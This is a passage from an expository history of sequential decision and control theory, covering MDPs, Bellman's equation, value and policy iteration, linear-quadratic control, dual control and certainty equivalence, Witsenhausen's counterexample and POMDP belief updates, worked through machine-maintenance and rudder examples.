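For the rudder, suppose each step costs the square of the error plus twice the square of the correction, since moving a rudder takes effort. We can then use the functional to rank three controllers that all bring the rudder into position from 8 degrees out. The controller that removes half the error at each step has a total cost of 128. Removing all of it at once costs 64 + 2 × 64 = 192, and the overshooting controller with g = 1.5 costs about 469.

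### Markov decision processes

*A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957), one of the founding papers on sequential decisions, arose from a problem in machine maintenance. A factory machine has several possible sources of failure, each of which could spoil an item or stop production. Before each item, the operator can carry on, inspect one of the sources, or replace parts without inspecting them first. Bellman wanted the policy with the lowest expected cost per item.

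The model that grew out of such problems, the Markov decision process (MDP), has these parts:

- a set S of states;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

A complete problem also specifies either the number of periods or a discount factor. The agent sees the state before each action. If the workshop's owner could see the machine's condition every morning, S would contain "sound" and "faulty", and A would contain the same four actions as before, with the same effects.

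The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about the transition probabilities, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. Once the present state and action are known, earlier states and actions make no difference to what happens next:

P(s_{t+1} | s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Whether a system has the Markov property depends on how the modeller describes its state. Suppose a sound machine were likely to break after running for three days in a row. "Sound" would then be an inadequate state, because the chance of a fault would also depend on the previous days. The modeller could restore the Markov property by adding the number of consecutive running days to the state. Bellman's factory machine has a state of this sort, which lists how many items the machine has produced since the operator last examined each source of failure.

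The same device works in general, because the modeller can always include the whole relevant history in the state. Garrabé and Russo point out that people often avoid this because a policy would then have to store long histories. Instead, they look for a shorter summary that still predicts the reward and the next state, and often adopt the Markov assumption because it makes the problem easier to solve.

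When the assumption is correct, the agent can ignore the past without doing worse. *Dual Effect in Stochastic Optimization* (Carpentier, 2015) compares three controllers of a system whose random disturbances are independent from one step to the next. The first can use all the past disturbances, the second all the past states, and the third only the present state. The best policy is the same for all three.

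### Bellman's equation

An agent needs a rule that gives the right action for its current state, but it doesn't need to decide today what it will do on every later day. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, began with the obvious method of listing every policy, computing its return and picking the highest. He thought this method failed because of "a demand for too much information".

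To find this rule, Bellman used what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first state and first decision were, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves be optimal for the state that results. Let V_N(s) be the highest expected return available from state s with N periods left, and let V₀(s) = 0. If the agent takes action a, it receives r(s, a) and moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). By the principle, it then does as well as anyone could from s′ with N − 1 periods left, so the rest is worth V_{N−1}(s′). Choosing the best first action gives

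V_N(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{N−1}(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This is Bellman's equation.

*Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Dreyfus's collection of Bellman's autobiographical excerpts, includes a colleague's complaint that the principle of optimality was not rigorous. Bellman agreed, and added that it was not even precise. For an MDP, however, the argument for it is short. Suppose an optimal policy did worse than it could from some state s′ that it had a positive probability of reaching. Better decisions from s′ onward would raise the return after s′ without changing the rewards already received or the chance of reaching s′. The total return would then rise, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

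This argument relies on the Markov property and on rewards adding up. Without the Markov property, the best continuation from s′ could depend on how the agent got there. Because rewards add up, a better continuation is better whatever the agent has earned so far. Suppose instead that the owner cares only about having at least 15 by the end of the week, to pay a bill. On the last day, the machine can do an ordinary job that earns 10 for certain, or a risky job that earns 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. An owner who already has 10 should take the ordinary job, and an owner who has nothing should take the risky one, even though their machines are in the same condition. Bellman's equation works again if the state includes the money earned so far, but this makes the problem larger.

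### The machine with its condition visible

The workshop's owner starts the calculation with the last day. A sound machine should run and earn 10. A faulty one should stand idle and earn nothing, because running it loses 20 and a repair would come too late. From these two values, the owner can work out the best action for the day before, then repeat the step for each earlier day. A sound machine should always run. A faulty one should either stand idle or be repaired, since running it loses money and inspecting it reveals nothing new.

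| Periods left | Value if sound | Faulty: idle now | Faulty: repair now | Value if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −12 + 10 = −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −12 + 20 = 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 + 8 = 8 | −12 + 30 = 18 | 18 |

Repairing the machine is profitable with three periods left but not with two, so the best action depends on the time remaining as well as the machine's condition. With four periods left, the owner should repair it immediately. Waiting one period would still leave time for a profitable repair, but the owner would lose a period of running the machine.

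The table also gives the value of seeing the machine's condition. With a fault probability of 0.3 and two periods, an owner who can see the condition expects 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14. The best policy with inspections was worth 4.7, so seeing the condition perfectly would be worth up to 9.3 more.

Over three or more periods, a faulty machine is worth exactly 22 less than a sound one, because the repair costs 12 and the lost day would have earned 10. Over a long time this gap matters little, and both machines earn an average of about 10 a day. Bellman proved a general result of this kind in the 1957 paper. If every action gives at least some fixed positive chance of moving from any state to any other, the best total return grows in proportion to the number of periods, at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting state. The workshop's machine doesn't meet that condition, because a sound machine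 never breaks, but Bellman noted that weaker conditions would also do. Some link between the states is necessary, because a faulty machine that couldn't be repaired would never earn anything.

### When a fixed plan is enough

In the visible machine problem, the owner doesn't need to look at the machine again after the first morning. If it starts faulty with three periods left, then under the best policy the owner repairs it and runs it for two days. The owner could write down those three actions in advance and earn the same 8. In any deterministic system, the initial state and the actions determine every later state, so an agent that knows the initial state can calculate every action its policy will prescribe and follow that list.

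Now suppose that a repair succeeds only 90% of the time. With three periods left and a faulty machine, the best fixed plan is still to repair and then run twice, but it is now worth

−12 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 2.

An owner who checks the machine after the repair will run it only if the repair worked, and expects to gain −12 + 0.9 × 20 = 6. This avoids the 10% chance of losing 40. Early (1970), in *Stochastic Optimal Control*, proved that the best feedback rule does at least as well as the best fixed plan for a broad class of control problems, as was already true of the workshop's inspections. Engineers had considered this obvious.

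Feedback still has no benefit in some random systems. In an example from Bellman's 1954 paper, a delicate mining machine can work in either of two gold mines, Anaconda or Bonanza. Suppose a dig in Anaconda yields 10 with probability 0.9, a dig in Bonanza yields 30 with probability 0.6, and otherwise the dig yields nothing and destroys the machine. Bonanza has the higher immediate expectation, 18 against 9. But if the miner plans one dig in each mine, starting in Anaconda yields 9 + 0.9 × 18 = 25.2 on average, and starting in Bonanza yields 18 + 0.6 × 9 = 23.4. The better rule is to divide the expected gain from each dig by the chance of losing the machine and choose the mine with the higher ratio, which is 9/0.1 = 90 for Anaconda and 18/0.4 = 45 for Bonanza. The miner can plan the whole sequence of digs in advance because the only unpredictable event is the loss of the machine, after which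 no decisions remain.

Real systems need feedback even when their models are deterministic. Athans explains that a model leaves out small effects and uses approximate values, and that a slight error in the starting state can grow with time. The real system will then drift from what the designer wanted, even if it follows a fixed plan that is perfect for the model.

Bellman's policies were the same kind of object as the engineers' feedback rules. In the excerpts collected by Dreyfus, Bellman describes a policy as the mathematical form of feedback control and admits that he should have applied dynamic programming to control theory several years earlier. In *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) explicitly treated feedback control as a decision process with many stages.

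### Value iteration and policy iteration

When a problem has no last day, there is nowhere to start working backwards. With a discount factor below 1, the agent can instead look for values that satisfy Bellman's equation on both sides at once:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

One way to find these values is to use the equation as an update rule, as the textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* explains. In value iteration, the agent starts with any guess, such as zero for every state, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the guesses converge on the true values. The agent stops when they barely change, and then picks the best action in each state.

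With a discount factor of 0.9, the workshop's values go as follows.

| Round | Sound | Faulty | Best action if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | idle |
| 2 | 19 | 0 | idle |
| 3 | 27.1 | 5.1 | repair |
| 4 | 34.4 | 12.4 | repair |
| Limit | 100 | 78 | repair |

The policy is right from the third round, but the values take 44 rounds to come within 1 of their limits.

In the 1950s, Ronald Howard used value iteration to work out which customers of the American retailer Sears, Roebuck should receive catalogues. Howard (2002) recalled that the model had about 50 states and moved forward one season at a time. The reward was the profit on a customer's purchases minus the cost of the catalogues. The method was slow on a vacuum-tube computer, but it found a policy that gave up some immediate profit for a better mix of future customers. The predicted gain was a few per cent, or several million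 dollars a year, and later results closely matched the prediction.

Howard suspected that there was a more direct route to the best policy, and after about six months had a method now called policy iteration:

1. Choose any policy.
2. Work out its exact value in every state, by solving one linear equation per state.
3. In each state, find the action that would be best if the agent took it once and then returned to the old policy.
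4. If any of these actions improves on the old one, adopt the new policy and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the owner starts with the policy of always idling, which is worth 0 in both states. Given those values, running a sound machine for one day is worth 10 and repairing a faulty one is worth −12, so the owner switches to running the machine when it is sound but still idles when it is faulty. The new policy is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 if the machine is sound and 0 if it is faulty. A repair is now worth −12 + 0.9 × 100 = 78, so the owner switches to repairing a faulty machine. The resulting policy is worth 100 if the machine is sound and 78 if it is faulty. No single change improves it, so the method stops after evaluating three policies.

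Each new policy is at least as good as the last. If taking the new action once and then going back to the old policy improves the result, taking the new action again at the next step improves it further, and so on. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies of this kind, so the improvements must end. When they do, the values satisfy Bellman's equation, and the policy is optimal. Solving the equations in step 2 can take a lot of computation when there are many states, so fewer rounds don't always mean less work.

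Bellman had published a related idea in 1954 called "approximation in policy space". Like Howard's method, it starts from a guessed policy and works out its value. It then improves that value by applying Bellman's equation repeatedly, whereas Howard's method evaluates each new policy exactly. Howard didn't know of Bellman's idea at the time, but thought it might have reached him indirectly through his adviser.

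### The curse of dimensionality

Backward induction takes far less calculation than comparing every policy. For the visible machine, the owner compares four actions in each of two states, which makes 8 calculations per period and 80 for ten periods. A policy for ten periods specifies one of four actions for each state in each period, so there are 4²⁰ policies, or about 1.1 trillion. For twenty periods, backward induction takes 160 calculations, and the number of policies rises to about 10²⁴.

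The saving applies to the number of periods but not to the number of states. If Bellman's factory machine has one source of failure, and the operator keeps count of up to 99 items since its last examination, there are 100 states. With three sources there are a million, and with five there are ten billion. Each additional source multiplies the number of states by 100, and the calculation must cover every state in every period. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

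In 1972 Athans thought that no existing or foreseeable computer would have enough fast memory to solve realistic control problems this way. Problems in which the agent cannot see the state are harder still, because the agent's probabilities for the possible states take the place of the state. Because of the computing time, Early gave up trying to solve a simple one numerically.

### A loss function that could be solved

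Control engineers avoided the curse in one important case by assuming that the next state is a linear function of the present state and the control, and that the cost is quadratic. A quadratic cost adds up the squares of the errors and the corrections. The rudder example above meets both assumptions, since the next error is x + u and the cost of each step is x² + 2u².

Suppose that the cost of everything after this step is K times the square of the next error. The controller then minimises

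x² + 2u² + K(x + u)².

The best correction is u = −Kx/(K + 2), and substituting it into the formula gives a total cost of (1 + 2K/(K + 2))x². This is still a number times x², so the controller needs only K, not a table with a row for every possible error. Working backwards from K = 0 gives K = 1, 1.67, 1.91 and 1.98, approaching 2, where the best correction is exactly half the error. The minimum total cost from 8 degrees is 2 × 8² = 128, as before.

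With many state variables, K becomes a matrix, and the rule for updating it is called the Riccati equation. For ten variables, the matrix contains 55 different numbers, whereas a table with 100 values for each variable would have 10²⁰ entries.

Convenience was part of the reason for choosing the quadratic cost. In Athans's design method, the engineer first finds an ideal trajectory using any suitable cost functional, then uses a quadratic cost to keep the plant close to it. The linear model is accurate only near the ideal trajectory, and the effects it omits grow roughly with the square of the deviation. Penalising squared deviations therefore keeps the plant where the model can be trusted. Athans remarks that, by the same reasoning, a designer with a quadratic model would need a cubic cost, but that the extra complexity may not be necessary because the linear-quadratic problem has a "nice"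 solution.

The weights on errors and corrections came from practice too. Athans reports that designers usually set them by experience and by simulating the system with different trial values, and that there was no generally agreed method. A larger weight on errors makes the controller act more strongly, and a larger weight on corrections makes it slower. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent begins with preferences, which determine its utilities and then its choices, whereas the control engineer often adjusts the loss function until the resulting behaviour looks right. The engineer then expresses preferences by judging one simulated run better than another, and uses the weights to produce the better run.

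A quadratic cost can be strange if taken literally as a statement of preferences. Athans, who wanted economists to use these methods, gives unemployment as an example of a state variable. A quadratic cost would make unemployment one point below its target as bad as unemployment one point above it, and a miss of two points four times as bad as either. Few governments would agree that the two one-point misses are equally bad, and perhaps nobody has considered whether four is the right ratio.

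A quadratic cost can better represent what someone wants when its weights come from a real objective. Almost any smooth cost function is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so a designer can derive the weights from the objective's curvature there, as in a method Athans describes. The resulting cost approximates the original objective for small deviations but is not reliable for large ones. The method also sometimes produces weights for which the standard solution doesn't work.

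An observer also can't determine from the controller alone what its designer wanted. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman started from a feedback rule and asked which quadratic costs, if any, it would minimize. For the rudder, any cost that weights squared corrections twice as heavily as squared errors leads to the rule of halving the error, so an observer can infer the ratio of the weights from the rule, but not their size. A controller with g = 1.5 also brings the rudder into position, but no positive weights on the squared errors and corrections would make it optimal.

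## Acting in order to learn, 1956 to 1974

The rudder's controller has information about the error before each correction and about how far a correction will move the rudder. If a controller lacks either piece of information, its action changes the system and can also change the information it will have when it next acts. Feldbaum (1960), an engineer in Moscow, introduced the idea of "dual control" for such problems in *Dual control theory. I*. In *Theory of dual control* (Feldbaum, 1961), he worked out one case in which the controller keeps a linear system steady and another in which it searches for the input that gives a plant its lowest output. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) describes a controller that combines trial actions, taken to learn, with directive actions, which bring the plant to the required state.

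An inspection in the workshop is purely a trial action, since it leaves the machine unchanged. A repair both makes the machine sound and ends the owner's doubt about its condition. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, say that a control has a dual effect if it can affect both the state and the estimation of the state.

### Three kinds of controller

In 1964, Dreyfus distinguished several types of control by how they use observations. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, made this distinction more precise by asking what a controller assumes about its future observations.

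- A fixed plan uses no observations at all.
- An open-loop feedback controller makes a new fixed plan after each observation, as in model predictive control, but always plans as if no more observations will come.
- A fully closed-loop policy also takes into account what it may observe later and how it will respond.

Tse remarks that engineers had used "feedback" and "closed-loop" interchangeably. The open-loop feedback controller and the fully closed-loop policy both operate in a closed loop in the ordinary sense, since observations affect their actions, but they choose those actions differently.

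The workshop owner who replans each morning is an open-loop feedback controller, and earns only 2 over two days. In a fixed plan, the second action is the same whether or not an alarm sounds, so an inspection looks like an expense with no benefit. If a neighbour inspected the machine for free and the alarm sounded, the owner would leave the machine idle. But the owner never pays for an inspection, because the plans don't account for the owner's later reaction to the alarm.

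Under the fully closed-loop policy, the agent works out on the first morning what it would do after each signal, and so finds that inspecting is worth 4.7. In this kind of calculation, which Bar-Shalom and Tse call "preposterior analysis", the agent works out what it would believe after each possible observation before making any.

The advantage of anticipation depends on how many days remain.

| Days left | Open-loop feedback controller | Expected total | Best closed-loop policy | Expected total |
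|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | runs | 2 | inspects | 4.7 |
| 3 | repairs | 8 | inspects | 10.4 |
| 4 | repairs | 18 | inspects | 18.82 |
| 5 | repairs | 28 | repairs | 28 |

With three or more days left, an immediate repair is the best fixed plan. Inspecting first can save the cost of the repair, but in 3% of cases the inspection misses a fault and the owner runs a faulty machine. A day with a faulty machine yields −20 instead of 10, so every extra day reduces the advantage of inspecting first by 0.03 × 30 = 0.9. By the fifth day the advantage is gone, and the two controllers behave identically.

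### Certainty equivalence

In one important class of problems, anticipation never helps. Suppose the state x is a number that changes according to

x_{t+1} = F x_t + G u_t + v_t,

where u is the control, v is random noise with a mean of zero, and F and G are known. The controller pays Qx² + Ru² at each step. It cannot see x, but it has a sensor whose reading is a multiple of x plus noise. If all the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, this is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem. The optimal action is

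u_t = −[G P_{t+1} F / (R + G² P_{t+1})] × E[x_t | history],

where E[x_t | history] is the controller's average estimate of the state given everything it has done and observed. The numbers P come from working backwards from the last step, where P is the weight on the final squared state, with the rule

P_t = Q + F² R P_{t+1} / (R + G² P_{t+1}).

This is the Riccati equation for a single state variable. For the rudder, it again leads to halving, but the controller now halves its estimate of the error. If it estimates the error at 8 degrees, it corrects by 4 degrees, just as it would if it could observe an 8-degree error directly.

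Engineers call this property certainty equivalence. The controller uses the rule that would be best if the state were observed exactly and there were no noise, but applies it to its estimate of the state. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, trace the term to economics, citing papers by Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. They distinguish certainty equivalence from the broader property of separation. Under separation, the best action depends on the history only through the estimate, but the rule that turns the estimate into an action may differ from the one for an observed state.

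Separation divides the engineer's work into estimation and control. A Kalman filter produces the estimate. *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1975) describes how the filter predicts the next state from the present estimate and the control, then adjusts the prediction in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected sensor readings. The engineer can design the control rule as if the state were visible.

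Two facts make this possible. First, the average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. If the estimated error is 8 with a variance of 3, the expected squared error after a correction u is (8 + u)² + 3, and the 3 does not affect the best u. Second, the correction is known exactly. A correction of −4 moves both the true error and the estimate by −4, so the gap between them stays the same. Experimenting has no benefit because no correction makes the rudder easier or harder to locate.

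The workshop meets neither condition. An owner who assumed the machine was in its more likely state would run it even if the probability of a fault were 0.4, and would lose 2 a day on average. Inspecting the machine also changes the owner's uncertainty, which a rudder correction cannot do.

### A theorem and its missing half

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, seemed to establish exactly when certainty equivalence holds. Their theorem covers linear systems with quadratic costs, but it allows any kind of sensor and doesn't require Gaussian noise. They concluded that certainty equivalence is optimal in such a system for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order. This means that past controls do not affect the covariance of the estimation error, which is the error's variance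 when there is a single state variable.

Certainty equivalence holds whenever there is no dual effect. Nearly half a century later, Derpich and Yüksel found that it can also hold when there is one, so the converse is false.

The mistake concerns a term in the expected cost that measures the harm from future uncertainty. If the certainty-equivalent action is optimal for every weight R on effort, either the control doesn't affect this term or the certainty-equivalent action minimises it for every R. The 1974 proof wrongly ruled out the second possibility on the grounds that changing R changes the certainty-equivalent action but not the term. When the estimated state is zero, however, the certainty-equivalent action is zero for every R. The term could also be smallest when the action is zero, and then the control would have a dual effect that never changed the best action.

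Derpich and Yüksel built a case of this kind with three time steps. The initial state and the noise at each step are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sensor gives no information at odd times and shows only whether the state is positive or negative at even times.

At time 1 the controller has only the starting distribution, so its estimate is 0 and the certainty-equivalent action is 0. If F and G are both 1, the state at time 2 has a mean equal to the first action and a variance of 2. With a first action of 0, the two signs are equally likely, and observing the sign cuts the variance from 2 to about 0.73. With a first action of 1.41, the state will probably be positive, so the sign is less informative and the variance falls only to about 1.12 on average. With a first action of 10, the sign is almost certain in advance, so the sensor provides almost no information.

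So the control has a dual effect. But an action of 0 also takes no effort and keeps the expected state on target, so it is best by every criterion, whatever the weights. At time 2 the controller acts for the last time and has no later decision to gather information for, so certainty equivalence is optimal there too.

The 1974 condition is also stricter than necessary, because it must hold for every possible sequence of controls, including absurd ones. Derpich and Yüksel replace it with a weaker condition on a set of policies that includes the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. If switching between policies in this set doesn't change the average covariance of the next estimation error, certainty equivalence is optimal.

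Their example is a sensor that is exact while the state stays between −M and M, and noisy outside that range. The disturbances are bounded, and M is large enough that a sensible controller always keeps the state within the range. An extreme control could push the state outside it and make the readings noisy, so the original condition fails, but this doesn't matter because no good policy would use such a control. The drawback of the weaker condition is that the engineer must know enough about the optimal policy to choose a set that contains it.

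### Caution and probing

Certainty equivalence usually fails when the agent doesn't know how strongly its actions affect the system. Suppose that, left alone, the state will be 10 at the next step, and the agent wants it as close to 0 as possible. An action u adds bu. The agent's estimate of b is 0.5, with a variance of 0.5. The expected squared error is then

(10 + 0.5u)² + 0.5u²,

apart from any noise. The certainty-equivalent controller treats b as exactly 0.5 and chooses u = −20. This makes the first term 0 but the second 200, whereas doing nothing would have cost only 100. The best action for a single step is about −6.7, with an expected cost of 66.7. The general rule in Åström's survey, when only b is unknown, divides by the square of the estimate plus its variance, where certainty equivalence divides by the square alone.

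This reduction in the size of the action is an example of caution. Bar-Shalom and Tse define the caution term as the part of the expected cost that comes from uncertainty the agent cannot now reduce, but whose effect depends on the action. The probing term is the part that comes from the uncertainty that will remain when the agent makes its later decisions. An agent probes when it acts partly to reduce that future uncertainty. In the example, a small u reduces the caution term because an unknown b multiplies u, while a large u reduces the probing term because a larger bu stands out more from the noise and so reveals more about b.

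A controller that is only cautious acts weakly when its estimate of b is poor. Weak actions reveal little about b, so the estimate may get worse and the next action weaker still. Åström calls this the turn-off effect and describes controllers that do nothing for long periods because of it. A certainty-equivalent controller has the opposite problem when its estimate of b is close to zero, because dividing by that estimate produces an enormous action. In simulations, dual controllers avoided both problems.

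An unknown parameter can complicate the calculation even for a single step. Schwartz and Steiglitz (1971), in *The identification and control of unknown linear discrete systems*, showed that an agent can estimate the parameters first and then use the estimates as if they were true, provided that the relevant parts of the control rule are linear in the unknown parameters. In one of their examples, a single unknown b also enters through its powers, so the agent needs the averages of b, b², b³ and so on, and it can't find the later ones by taking powers of the first. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the averages of b and b² are both 0.5, while the square of b's average is 0.25.

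### Comparing controllers by simulation

Researchers could rarely compute the best closed-loop policy exactly because of the curse of dimensionality. According to Åström, the calculation was feasible with only one or two unknown parameters. In the 1970s, researchers therefore devised approximations and tested them on simulated systems.

Tse tested an approximate dual controller on a simulated system with three state variables and six unknown parameters. Over 20 runs of 20 steps each, Tse compared it with a certainty-equivalent controller and an ideal controller that knew the parameters. When the task was to bring one state variable to a target at the end, the average loss was 114 for the certainty-equivalent controller, 14 for the dual controller and 6 for the ideal one. When all three variables had to reach targets, the average losses were 104, 28 and 15, respectively.

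Certainty equivalence did slightly better on the harder task. Tse attributes this to accidental learning, because the task forced the controller to act more strongly towards the end and these actions happened to reveal the parameters. The dual controller used more effort near the start, especially on the harder task, where it most needed to know the parameters. A run of the dual controller took 45 seconds on a Univac 1108, compared with 6 seconds for certainty equivalence. The difference in control cost is large, though twenty runs is a small sample.

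The 1976 study by Bar-Shalom and Tse used a simpler system and 10,000 runs for each controller, enough to find the best first action by search. The state starts at 0 and follows

x_{t+1} = 0.7x_t + bu_t + 3.5 + noise.

The controller acts twice and observes the state exactly, but b is unknown and has a variance of 0.5. The two cases below differ only in the expected value of b.

| Controller | First action, b expected to be −0.5 | Average cost | First action, b expected to be 0 | Average cost |
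|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 5.30 | 17.18 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Open-loop feedback | 2.69 | 12.53 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Closed-loop approximation | 2.00 | 12.65 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Best first action | 2.46 | 12.50 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

When b is probably negative, a positive action helps steer the state and also gives information about b. The open-loop feedback controller therefore learns about b without planning to, and does almost as well as possible. When b is equally likely to be positive or negative, acting in either direction has no expected steering benefit, so the controller chooses 0, learns nothing about b, and chooses 0 again. A first action of 1.67 adds about 1 to the expected cost of the first step, but it cuts the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06, so the second action can push the state in the right direction.

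This was the only one of seven cases in which probing mattered more than caution. In the other six, the open-loop feedback controller beat the closed-loop approximation, and in one of them certainty equivalence did too. An exact closed-loop policy could never do worse on average than either of these methods, so the losses come from the approximation. The tests also had only two steps, which left little time to benefit from learning.

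Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, used ten steps. The target was 0 for the first nine, and the experiment varied the target for the tenth. Each controller began with rough estimates from five earlier observations. These are the average costs over 100 runs:

| Final target | Parameters known | Certainty equivalence | Cautious | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 17.36 | 9.67 | 10.49 |
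| 10 | 5.65 | 31.98 | 46.53 | 18.72 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

The further the final target was from 0, the more information the controller needed by the last step, and the more it gained from probing in earlier steps. Neither certainty equivalence nor caution consistently outperformed the other.

In a second experiment, Norman made the state persist from one step to the next, so that the effects of an early experiment lasted longer. With a final target of 10, the cautious controller now did better than the dual one, with an average cost of 15.94 against 20.54 over the original trial and two repetitions. An agent has to decide how much to probe using the same poor estimates that probing is meant to improve. In one run, the true effect of a unit of control was 1, but the initial estimate was 0.157. Because this estimate made its actions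 seem weak, the dual controller chose −8.1 as an experiment. The state moved much further than predicted, and the controller then had to correct for this. Its total cost was 47.7, compared with 12.4 for the cautious controller.

Industry mostly did not use probing. Åström wrote that the general non-linear theory had found no practical applications, though it helped engineers understand simpler controllers. Certainty-equivalent controllers that kept updating their parameter estimates were already used in an ore crusher, paper-industry processes and a supertanker's autopilot.

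### When the second controller does not know what the first knew

The solution for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise also requires the controller to remember everything. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) uses a problem with two actions to show what can happen when the controller does not.

The state x₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁, which incurs a penalty of k²u₁² and makes the state x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller sees only x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1, not x₀ or u₁. It subtracts u₂ without penalty, and the remainder incurs a penalty of (x₁ − u₂)². The two controllers share the total penalty and can agree on their rules in advance.

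Affine rules, which make each action a multiple of the observation plus a constant, were the natural candidates for the best rules. With σ = 10 and k = 0.1, the expected cost is about 0.99 if the first controller does nothing and the second has to estimate x₁ from a noisy reading. If the first controller cancels x₀ completely, the expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The best pair of affine rules also has an expected cost of about 0.99.

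Witsenhausen found a much better pair. The first controller moves the state to +10 if x₀ is positive and to −10 if it is negative. If x₀ is 7, for example, it adds 3, at a cost of 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. The first controller thus uses the state to send the second a message, either +10 or −10, and the two are easy to distinguish when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The second controller can then remove almost the whole state. The expected cost is 2(1 − √(2/π)), or about 0.404, nearly all of it from the first action.

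If the second controller remembered x₀, the first would not need to send it a message. The first could do nothing, the second could subtract x₀, and the cost would be zero. *Dual Effect for Multi-Agent Stochastic Input-Output Systems*, a textbook chapter, points out that linear systems with linear observations have no dual effect under fixed plans if each controller has all the earlier observations. In Witsenhausen's problem, the first action changes how much the second controller can learn, even though every equation is linear.

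The problem is artificially small, but its pattern of information is common. Witsenhausen mentions controllers with limited memory, air traffic control from widely separated stations, and every communication system, since the sender and the receiver never have the same data. The workshop would have this pattern if one person inspected the machine and another, who hadn't heard the result, decided whether to run it.

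Later work showed that the result depends on the cost function as well as the missing information. *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* (Bansal and Basar, 1987) proved that, in a family of problems that includes Witsenhausen's, affine rules are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two actions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product because x₁ includes u₁ and the final square multiplies x₁ by u₂. *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Rotkowitz, 2006) kept the system but replaced the expected cost with the induced norm, the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance, and showed that linear rules are best under that criterion.

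Witsenhausen proved that the original problem has an optimal pair of rules, but did not find it. *An ordinal optimization approach to optimal control problems* (1999) reports a solution 50% better than Witsenhausen's. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) applies a newer method to the same two actions.

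## Hidden states and beliefs, from 1965

An agent that remembers everything has a longer history to store after every step. If the workshop's owner inspected the machine every morning for 30 days, there would be over a billion possible sequences of signals, and a policy would need an instruction for each. In linear systems with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter avoids this problem by replacing the history with an estimate and its variance. For a machine that is either sound or faulty, the natural summary is the probability that it is faulty.

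### The partially observable model

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP, but the agent doesn't see the state. The model adds three parts:

- a set of observations;
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′;
- an initial belief, which gives the probability of each state before the first action.

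In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) borrows Howard's picture of an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads. In a POMDP, fog covers the pond and the frog is no longer certain which pad it is on.

In the workshop, an inspection sets off the alarm with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound. The other three actions produce the same blank observation in either state.

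An agent that reacts only to its latest observation can do very badly in such a system. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes one with two states that look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns a reward of 1, while the other leaves it in place and earns a reward of −1. The action that earns 1 in one state earns −1 in the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could see the state would earn a total of 10. If the agent can't see the state and has no memory, it earns −8 at best by always taking the same action, and averages 0 by choosing at random. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions and earn at least 8, whichever state it starts in.

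### Updating the belief

Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and observes o. Before the observation arrives, the probability that the new state is s′ is the sum of P(s′ | s, a) b(s) over all the old states s. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of observing o in s′, and divides by the total probability of observing o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

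The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all the new states, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

For the machine, the belief is a single number b, the probability of a fault, which starts at 0.3. As in the earlier calculation, an alarm has probability 0.34 and moves b to 0.794, while silence has probability 0.66 and moves b to 0.045. A repair gives no signal but removes any fault, so it moves b to 0 whatever its previous value.

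The arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds of a fault start at 3 to 7. Each alarm multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each silent inspection divides them by 9. Two alarms make the odds 243 to 7, a probability of 0.972. An alarm and a silent inspection, in either order, bring the belief back to 0.3. The belief after 30 inspections depends only on the number of alarms, so the billion possible histories lead to just 31 different beliefs.

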